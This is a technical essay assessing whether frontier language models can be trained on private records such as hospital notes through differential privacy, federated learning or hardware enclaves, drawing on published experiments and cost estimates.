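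Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error. Private gradient descent changes how the training program builds that list:

1. It draws a random batch of about $B$ examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each one.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length $C$ down to $C$.
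3. It averages the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$ to every number in the average, and updates the weights with the result.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2 C^2}{B^2} I\right)$$

Clipping limits how far any example can move the average gradient to $C/B$, and the noise is proportional to that limit. The noise multiplier $\sigma$, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch determine epsilon and delta. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so longer training needs more noise for the same guarantee.

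The batch has to be enormous because training adds noise to every weight's gradient. Across $M$ weights, the noise has a total length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{M}/B$, while the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than $C$. Google's VaultGemma, the billion-weight model, used a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 0.614. With a batch size $B$ of 1,024 examples, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With the batch of 517,989 that Google used, it is about 0.04 times as long. A smaller batch would need somewhat less noise for the same epsilon, because training would use each example less often, but the reduction would be far smaller than the roughly 500-fold cut needed to offset the smaller batch.

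Larger models need larger batches to keep the same ratio of noise to signal. By the same formula, a model with a trillion weights would need about 16 million examples per batch, about 32 times as many as VaultGemma. This estimate is a little too high, because the noise spreads over every direction in which the weights could move, while the useful signal is concentrated in a few.

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, take this into account and still find that the signal's share of each update shrinks with the square root of a layer's width. They stress that a model can learn usefully even when the noise is larger than the signal. Their method lets developers find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one, avoiding expensive trial runs. But it doesn't remove any noise, and GPT-2 was the largest kind of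 language model they tested.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues at Google worked out how private training changes the best use of a computing budget. They trained models of up to 778 million weights, each without noise and at 18 noise levels, and fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise.

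For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. With $10^{22}$ operations, it has about 100 million weights instead of about 10 billion. Private training with an epsilon between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with the usual 20.

Weakening the privacy guarantee doesn't restore normal scaling. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out who was in the data, the best ratio of tokens to weights behaved more like the ratio at an epsilon of 1 than the ratio in ordinary training.

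Extra computing also eventually stops helping. With 100 million people each contributing one passage, and an epsilon of 1, the gains ran out at about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Further gains require more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. Epic trained Comet on records from about as many patients. If the law carried over to coded medical records, the best private version of Comet at that epsilon would be about a ninth the size of Epic's largest, even though Epic's own versions kept improving with size.

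McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well with differential privacy could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. Without privacy, twice as many examples could support a model of about 20 billion weights. Choosing the right model size, batch size and number of steps cut the computing needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with naive setups. Still, spending more on chips, as frontier developers usually do, helps only up to a point.

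### VaultGemma

Google applied these laws to VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), says the model was trained on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an ordinary model, Gemma 2. VaultGemma therefore shows what the method requires, but Google used no private archive to train it. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

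By those figures, training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, and took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Without privacy, the best model size for that much computation would be about 50 billion weights by the usual formula. The fitted law predicted VaultGemma's final error to within 1%, so its other predictions are somewhat credible at this scale.

Google compared VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later had the same models write encyclopedia articles on given topics and measured the percentage of their claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

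| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likely next event (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, science topics (Ramesh and colleagues) | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Supported claims, AI topics (Ramesh and colleagues) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The older GPT-2 does better on one test, but it is also 50% larger. VaultGemma loses the most on trivia, which fits the way the method works, because a model is unlikely to learn a fact that appears in only a few sequences when noise is added during training. The results on the science topics fit this too. VaultGemma got no more claims right than GPT-2, even though the topics' Wikipedia articles date from after 2020,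 so VaultGemma probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on thirty made-up facts, such as the capitals of invented places, and varied how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none. The experiment was small, and a much larger batch would lower those thresholds. But it suggests that a model trained this way would learn little from the notes of a few dozen patients with a rare disease.

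Google found no sign that VaultGemma had memorized its training data, but every ordinary Gemma model it tested had memorized some. The test checked whether a model would continue a passage from its training data almost word for word, so it would not have caught a fact that the model could put in its own words.

Nobody appears to have published a larger language model pretrained with differential privacy since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of such a model in September 2026. A developer may have trained a larger one in secret, but the scaling laws give little reason to try with the data now available.

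### One patient, ten sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence, not a person. Suppose a developer trained a model in the same way on hospital notes, and one patient's notes filled ten sequences. Removing her from the data would mean removing ten sequences, and the definition covers one removal at a time. Each removal can multiply the probability of a result by $e^2$ and add to the delta, so after ten of them

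$$\varepsilon_{10} = 10 \times 2 = 20, \qquad \delta_{10} = 1.1\times10^{-10} \times \frac{e^{20}-1}{e^{2}-1} \approx 0.008$$

With an epsilon of 20, a patient's presence in the data can make a result up to 485 million times as likely. A delta of 0.008 would by itself permit a procedure that published the records of one patient in 120. Together these give almost no formal protection, and the guarantee weakens quickly as a patient contributes more sequences. At thirteen sequences, delta exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits anything. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study averaged about 37,000 tokens of notes, or 36 sequences.

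The arithmetic gives a worst case that holds for any differentially private method. For private gradient descent, *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-source software can compute the guarantee for a group of examples directly, and the result would be tighter. It would still be weaker than the original guarantee, because private training lets a model learn information that is repeated across examples. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model of that name, explains that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence but will generally know one that occurs in many. A diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note for six years could count as the second kind.

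Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where the data maps clearly to people. The developer would then treat everything about a patient as one example and clip its gradient as a whole. The guarantee would cover the whole patient, but there would be far fewer examples. Ronaghi and colleagues' billion tokens make nearly a million sequences but come from only 26,948 patients. McKenna and colleagues note that the batch size beyond which further increases stop helping grows roughly in proportion to $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$, where $N$ is the number of units protected and $T$ the number of steps. With patients as the units instead of sequences, $N$ is about a 36th as large, so the largest useful batch is too, and the noise is correspondingly worse.

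VaultGemma's training mixture contained about 13 billion sequences. That is more than the number of people alive, so no dataset with one unit per patient could be that large.

### Training publicly first and privately second

A cheaper route is to pretrain on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private records. The model has already learned the language by then, so it has less to learn from them. Fine-tuning can also change far fewer numbers. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on of about 1 million numbers beside a model of 1 billion weights. At the same batch size and noise multiplier, the noise vector is then about 32 times shorter than when training all the weights. Google is promoting this approach to companies, and *Private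 Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a full workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data.

A model trained with differential privacy usually writes fluently, but it's less clear that it has learned much from the private data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some written after its original training data ended. On new AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached only 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. On science topics, it kept about a third of the gain. The model retained what it had learned from public text, so privacy mainly reduced its learning of new information, which is the reason to use private data.

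*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports much more favorable results, but its test had no medical content. Models fine-tuned on clinical text at epsilons of 8, 2 and 0.5 scored almost the same as one another and better than a model fine-tuned without privacy. The test was 50 general sentences, and the model tuned without privacy did badly because it had overfitted to clinical notes. The scores were perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts the next word. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately tuned models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong.

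Critics also object that "private" describes only the second stage. The public text may contain personal information that people never meant to publish, and adding noise later doesn't make the model forget it. The *VaultGemma* report gives this as a reason to pretrain privately from the start, since a company could otherwise give users a false sense of security. The objection matters a good deal for how developers describe their products, but less for whether private fine-tuning can unlock new data. A hospital deciding whether to share its notes cares about the privacy of those notes, and the developer has already trained on the web.

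The hospital has a harder time knowing how much protection it gets in practice. Marek and colleagues measured, again by AUROC, how well an attacker could tell which examples a model had seen in fine-tuning. At an epsilon of 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 when the private data resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 when it didn't. Without differential privacy, the attack was nearly always right.

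The researchers conclude that similar data is at greater risk, but the difference is small, and the results at an epsilon of 0.1 cast some doubt on the measurements. That epsilon should limit the attacker's score to about 0.525, but the averages were 0.64 and 0.61. Either the private training had a flaw or something other than leakage, perhaps a difference between the seen and unseen examples, helped the attacker.

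### Private synthetic text

Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data. A hospital could fine-tune a small model on its notes with differential privacy, have it write millions of artificial notes, and give those to a frontier developer. The developer could then train on them normally, with no noise, clipping or limit on size. Frontier developers already train on trillions of synthetic tokens, so this suits them better than private pretraining does.

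However many artificial notes the small model writes, they can contain only what it learned through the noise. Ramesh and colleagues' GPT-J experiment is a fair test of such a generator because the model had to write whole articles from their titles. Human raters checked a sample of the better articles and found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's, even with a loose privacy guarantee (epsilon of 16). The private models also tended to repeat the same false claims, so generating more text would not average out the errors.

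Private generators should do better with common patterns, such as how a discharge summary is organized or how diabetes usually progresses. Google's phone keyboards similarly need to learn phrases that huge numbers of people type. But a frontier model can already learn many common medical patterns from textbooks and public research.

Leaving out the noise would keep more of the detail, but the artificial records may not be safe, even though they describe nobody. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues that a program that writes patient histories one event at a time can memorize real ones, just as a language model memorizes text. Auditors can add random invented records to the training data and see whether the generator later reproduces them. A match proves memorization, because a random record is too unlikely to appear by chance, but the lack of a match is much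 weaker evidence that the generator is safe.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Some researchers think the formal guarantee is stricter than most data owners need. It assumes an attacker who may know everything else in the dataset and wants to learn a single bit, such as whether someone was in it. Reconstructing a whole record is much harder. McKenna and colleagues cite earlier work in which epsilons above 1,000 defended against reconstruction. The patient with ten sequences may therefore be safer in practice than an epsilon of 20 suggests. But for an HIV clinic's records, being in the data is itself the secret, and a hospital's lawyers may want a strong formal guarantee.

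Ganesh and colleagues propose a looser standard for an organization that trains on its own files. It treats the existence of a secret as public and limits only the chance that someone can reconstruct its contents. The organization can also protect some secrets more strongly than others, so a trading firm could guard the code for its investment strategy more closely than its file-handling code. In their experiments, this cut the noise about eightfold and the test error by about 7.5%, compared with ordinary private training on the whole dataset.

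Ganesh and colleagues argue for this relaxation because the organization that owns the data also trains the model, so it can decide for itself how much risk to take. A hospital's patients have no such control, and Ganesh and colleagues accept that patient data calls for the stricter standard. A company that supplies its files to OpenAI or Google could choose how much risk to accept for its own trade secrets, but not for its customers' details. It would also have to list the secrets and find every document that contains them, which Ganesh and colleagues call perhaps the most challenging part of using their definition.

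## Whether frontier models can be trained by federated learning

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals, but it doesn't help when a hospital won't let its notes leave the building. Federated learning avoids this by sending the model to the hospital and training it there. Teams have trained language models of about 70 billion weights with federated learning or methods derived from it, though mostly on public text.

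### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging. In each round, the coordinator sends out the model, the data holders train it locally and return their weight changes, and the coordinator combines these before the next round (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*).

Combining usually means taking an average in which larger datasets count for more. If holder $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and finishes the round with weights $\theta_k$, the new model is

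$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Suppose three hospitals hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the notes, and one of the model's weights ends the round at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 respectively. Its new value is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.79. Training stops when the model's error stops falling.

Phone makers use federated learning to improve predictive text across millions of phones, each holding a few messages. Hospitals and drug companies use it in groups of perhaps ten, each with many records and its own computers. Only groups of institutions are relevant to training frontier models, because a phone can't store one, let alone train it.

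### What an exchange costs

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it once over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about 4.4 hours. Ordinary training combines the machines' results after every step, and Google's VaultGemma took 100,000 steps. A federation that trained a trillion-weight model this way for as many steps would spend about 50 years on uploads alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years.

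The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change. The coordinator averages these changes and applies the result with momentum, which amplifies changes that recur in the same direction across rounds. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea back to federated learning on consumer devices. Epoch AI reports that sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. Exchanging every 100 steps would cut the 50 years to about six months.

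Compression saves more bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of it that volunteers used to train a language model of the same name over the internet. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, and added the rest to its next update. At that rate, an update to a trillion-weight model shrinks from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which a gigabit link can carry in under four minutes.

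It isn't clear how much compression a frontier model would tolerate late in training, when the remaining improvements are small. In simulations in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a small language model learned well early on with 1 bit per value, but a tiny network trained to completion needed about 5 bits. Covenant's loss also began to level off near the end, and the team found that shrinking the combined step helped.

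### The largest models trained across distant sites

Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing to each round. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Meta's Llama 2, which trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as many tokens.

| Model | Weights | Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Choosing the likely next event (HellaSwag) |
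|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Internet | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | Data center | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is therefore about as good as a leading open model from 2023. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Their connections were probably faster than the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues state. At that speed, downloading everyone else's updates would take about ten minutes, but at 500 megabytes per second it would take about 75 seconds.

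Google has tested a more flexible version, in which sites don't wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight groups of chips trained models of up to 9 billion weights, and the results matched ordinary training at every size tested.

A larger model, Orion-100B, was trained on 48 A100 chips in five US data centers at roughly 65% of the speed of centralized training, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Each of Covenant's participants had to hold the whole model, which limits the model to what the smallest participant's memory can hold, according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*. Splitting one model among several machines avoids that limit but is a bad fit for private data, because the machines have to pass each other intermediate results computed from the text. Something derived from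 a hospital's notes would leave the hospital at every step.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest frontier models. It expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. They may still split a training run among their own sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

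These projects also distribute the computing, not the data. Covenant's organizers assigned public web text to participants and detected cheating by checking whether each update improved the model more on the assigned text than on other text. That check requires access to the text, so a coordinator couldn't run it on hospital notes it isn't allowed to see.

### The three-laboratory model

The closest thing to a large federated model trained on secret data comes from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced a prototype called Chandler in December 2025. Each laboratory trains on its own data, and the software averages the three sets of weights after each phase of training. Although all three laboratories belong to the same government program, their executives signed a memorandum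 of understanding before sharing weights.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights on scientific papers published after Meta had finished collecting its data. The papers were split evenly among the laboratories. Training the 8-billion-weight model sped up almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32, on both AMD and NVIDIA chips. The laboratories then moved the system to classified computers and used it to train on their proprietary data.

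The published results are about speed. They don't show how much the models improved, or whether training on all the data in one place would have produced a better model. The test on scientific papers also couldn't show much about uneven data, because each laboratory got an equal share of the same kind of material.

Memory was the first practical problem. One copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 gigabytes, and the coordinating computer had to handle a copy from each site. Streaming the weights from files and storing them with fewer bits solved the problem. Kotevska and colleagues think exchanging full weights will become impractical for models with a trillion weights, so sites will have to send small add-ons or only the largest weight changes.

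### Uneven data and unequal machines

Real institutions have different data. If a cancer center and a children's hospital each trained a copy of the same model, the copies would become more different the longer they trained separately. An average of the two might perform worse on each hospital's data than the copy trained there.

Federated fine-tuning seems to work even when data is uneven across sites. In another experiment that Kotevska and colleagues describe, four US supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on chemistry problems, each specializing in different kinds of task. The shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it consistently beat the models each site trained alone. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that federated fine-tuning on uneven data came close to training on pooled data.

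Much less evidence exists about pretraining. *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most federated research concerns fine-tuning. Even the paper's pretraining method freezes the language model and trains only the component that connects it to an image encoder. This gap matters less if a developer pretrains on public text in its own data center and uses federated learning only for a later stage, as the three laboratories did.

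Institutions' computers also differ in chips, memory and software, and sit behind firewalls that no single operator controls, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026). If the coordinator waits for every site, training runs at the speed of the slowest. Google's system instead gives slower sites a short grace period, then uses the updates from whichever sites are ready. Google tested this on two generations of chips, where the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and added a further 10% variation in speed. The model scored 55.3 on text tasks, against 54.4 when the coordinator waited for every group and 51.4 without the grace period.

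Shared supercomputers add another delay because each training job joins a queue. Kotevska and colleagues found that this wait could be longer than the training. Hospitals that rent cloud computers would avoid the queue, but each round would still have to wait for the least available participant.

### What updates reveal

In *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, Amazon researchers tested how well an attacker could reconstruct images of handwritten letters from a model's weight updates. They recovered an image exactly when the update came from that image alone, and recovered three images from an update based on seven. A hospital's update would mix far more records, which should make reconstruction harder, but Kotevska and colleagues say nobody has measured the leakage from shared weights under realistic conditions at frontier scale.

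Secure aggregation hides each site's update and reveals only the total. Suppose three hospitals want to add their changes to one weight, which are 5, 8 and 2. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (5) | 31 | −40 | 14 |
| Hospital B (8) | −12 | 25 | −5 |
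| Hospital C (2) | 7 | −9 | 4 |
| Total announced | 26 | −24 | 13 |

Each hospital adds the pieces in its column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 15, the correct sum, but nobody has learned another hospital's number. Real systems do this for every weight, with random numbers drawn from a very large range.

Secure aggregation protects a few institutions less well than a million phones. If hospitals A and B shared their numbers, they could subtract their total of 13 from the overall 15 and get C's. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to catch a faulty or malicious participant, since the coordinator can't inspect individual updates. And it conflicts with the kind of compression Covenant used. In that method each site sends its own largest changes, but the pieces can be added only if every site sends the same positions. Sites would have to agree on positions in advance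 or send much more data.

The combined update can still reveal records. In the Amazon test, a dishonest participant could recover others' images from it. Adding noise at an epsilon of 1.5 stopped this but cut accuracy from 90% to 78%. Secure aggregation reduces the noise each participant must add. If the coordinator could see each of ten hospitals' updates, every hospital would have to add the full amount of noise. When it sees only the total, each can add about a third as much, because independent noise from ten sources adds up to roughly the full amount. That helps a federation get closer to the results of centralized private training, but the combined model still loses a lot of performance, as VaultGemma did.

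### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, does away with the rounds. Each data owner trains a separate module once, and the developer joins the modules afterward. The starting point is a public model of 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner copies this model, duplicates the parts that do much of the processing within each layer, freezes the originals and trains only the duplicates on its own data, for 50 billion tokens. Because every owner's module learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the modules also work reasonably well with one another. When Shi and colleagues skipped training alongside the frozen model in a smaller version, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

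In the finished model, a router decides which modules process each token. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, the router scores module $i$ by multiplying $x$ by a vector $r_i$ that its owner supplied. The four highest-scoring modules then contribute to the output

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top 4}} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\; M_i(x)$$

where $M_i(x)$ is module $i$'s result and the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$. No other part of the model has trained on that data, so nothing needs retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed elsewhere.

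The full version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for any token. Its average score across 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model, a gain of 24%, though the paper's headline figure is 41%. About half of the gain came from math, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart lowered quality, but not by a lot.

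The closed datasets were stand-ins, such as news articles, Reddit posts and computer code, and much of this material is already in the training data of frontier models. A frontier developer's public model would already be far better at math and code, so there would be less to gain. Each module adds more than 4 billion weights to a 7-billion-weight model, which might be manageable for ten data owners but not for ten thousand.

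Sharing a module can also reveal the data it was trained on. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents in the math dataset almost exactly when given their opening words, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data, and patient records would need it. An owner must also trust the developer to delete a withdrawn module, since the developer has a copy.

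### Which obstacle stops a frontier developer

Bandwidth is the easiest obstacle to overcome. Even without compression, a 10-gigabit link could carry a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes, and sites need to exchange updates only occasionally. They can reduce traffic further by sending only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. This cut communication by 98.5% in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026).

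Hospitals' lack of chips is a bigger problem. They are unlikely to buy enough for this purpose, but a frontier developer could rent the chips on their behalf. Covenant's participants each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and Macrocosmos prices eight at about $50 an hour. In proportion, a trillion-weight model would need about 110 chips at every site. Training it on one pass through the 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health would take about as much computing as the whole Covenant run, and would cost roughly $1.6 million at the same price. A mixture-of-experts model would cost less because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

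The loss of quality from federated training looks tolerable if no noise is added. Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites instead of one lowers quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a third. Nobody has shown that this holds for a frontier-sized model and uneven private data, but a developer could test it.

The need to keep the weights secret is much harder to get around, because administrators at every site can see them, as Guo and colleagues point out. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving their most valuable asset to the IT departments of ten hospitals. Sending only adapters doesn't help, because a site needs the rest of the model to train them, and data owners in FlexOlmo also need a copy of the public model. The three laboratories avoided the problem by starting from Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that publishes its weights could avoid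 it too, but the leading companies keep their best models closed.

Guo and colleagues suggest running the training at each site inside an enclave, so that only approved code can read the weights. That would protect the developer, but if both sides trust enclaves, it is simpler to send the encrypted notes to an enclave in the developer's data center, where the chips already are. Federated learning would then be worth using mainly for owners who can't let even encrypted copies leave, such as the weapons laboratories.

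## Whether enclaves can protect private data during training

An enclave lets a data owner send encrypted records to a data center whose staff can't read them. On a single server, using one slows training by about a tenth. But nobody appears to have published results from a protected training job on more than eight chips. An enclave also doesn't stop the finished model from repeating what it memorized.

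### From the owner's files to the trained model

Suppose a hospital will let a developer train on its notes, provided that only an agreed training program ever reads them. Guo and colleagues describe most of the necessary steps in their design for federated learning, and the steps work much the same way when all the training happens in one place:

1. The hospital encrypts the notes and keeps the key. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single note.
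2. The developer loads the training program into an enclave. The processor computes a hash of the software and includes it in an attestation report, which it signs with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the software's hash with that of the program it approved. The report also contains a public key, which the hospital uses to open an encrypted connection to the enclave.
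4. If everything matches, the hospital sends the decryption key over that connection.
5. The program decrypts the notes inside the enclave, checks them against the hospital's hash and trains on them.
6. The program sends out only the agreed output, such as the new weights.

The hash of the notes is most useful when several owners contribute, because it stops any of them from swapping in different data after training starts. It can't show that the original data was good. In Guo and colleagues' prototype, the protection cut training speed by 5% on a simple image task. The hash checks slowed reading from disk by up to 40%, but this had little effect on overall speed because training spends most of its time computing.

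The attestation report is useful only if the hash covers the training code. In some setups, the hardware hashes only the small program that starts the operating system, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about the training code from a genuine report. A newer arrangement called confidential containers covers the whole workload.

### Who the owner still has to trust

The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it must trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, lists the assumptions that AMD built no back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws.

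The hospital also has to trust whoever wrote the training program. Attestation shows which code the enclave loaded, but not whether the code is correct. If a bug made the program write patients' names to an unencrypted log, the attestation report would still look normal.

The hospital could have an expert read the source code first, but the expert would then need to confirm that the enclave is running that code. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program with the same hash. According to perfectforward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for the enclave services that run their AI models. A frontier developer would also have to show its training code to outsiders, which it may be as reluctant to do as sharing its weights.

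The connection between the hospital and the enclave is another weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the client verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). In the hospital's case, the attacker could end up with the decryption key.

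### Extending protection to graphics chips

For years enclaves existed only on ordinary processors, while developers trained models on graphics chips. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip on the market with an enclave, and its successor, the B200, has one too. In protected mode, a hardware firewall blocks the server's processor from reading a reserved region of the H100's memory.

Training also moves data between chips, and an operator could tap the wires. The system therefore encrypts all traffic between the processor and a graphics chip, including the commands that tell the chip what to compute. It also encrypts traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between graphics chips. The data owner checks two attestation reports, one for the processor's enclave and one for the graphics chips.

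Calculations inside each chip run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from communication between chips, so it depends heavily on how often they exchange data.

### Measured slowdowns

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured the overhead of running language models in enclaves on H100s and on ordinary processors. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, but they had to imitate NVIDIA's encryption in software because the company had not released the drivers for protected training on several chips.

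The best figures for current hardware come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and then off. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection.

| Task | Setup | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | H100 (Chrapek and Copik) | 4% to 8% less output |
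| Running a model | Processors without graphics chips (Chrapek and Copik) | Under 10% less output |
| Running a model | B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1% to 3% less output |
| Running a model | One B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 34% to 39% less output |
| Training | Four chips, imitated encryption, default settings (Lee and colleagues) | 8.7 times as long on average |
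| Training | Eight chips, imitated encryption, default settings (Lee and colleagues) | 16 times as long on average |
| Training | Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 10% to 13% longer |
| Training | Eight B200s, 8-bit arithmetic (Asad and Grunseid) | 24% longer |

When a model is running, the standard software loses time because it waits for each new token to be copied back to the processor before starting the next step. Asad and Grunseid moved that copying into the background, which removed nearly all of the penalty on a single chip.

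The two sets of training results are much further apart. In the method that Lee and colleagues tested, every chip holds a copy of the model, and the chips combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ chips and $k$ separate exchanges per training step, each chip has to encrypt or decrypt data

$$4k(n-1)$$

times per step. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight model, needed 142 exchanges per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four chips and 3,976 on eight. Training it took 41.6 times as long on four chips. When Lee and colleagues grouped the gradients into fewer, larger transfers, it still took about three times as long.

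Their imitation probably overstates the overhead on today's chips. They checked it against only one real H100, so the check didn't cover traffic between graphics chips. They also trained GPT-2 XL on one example at a time per chip, so there was very little computing to offset the encryption overhead. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 10% to 13% is better evidence for the B200.

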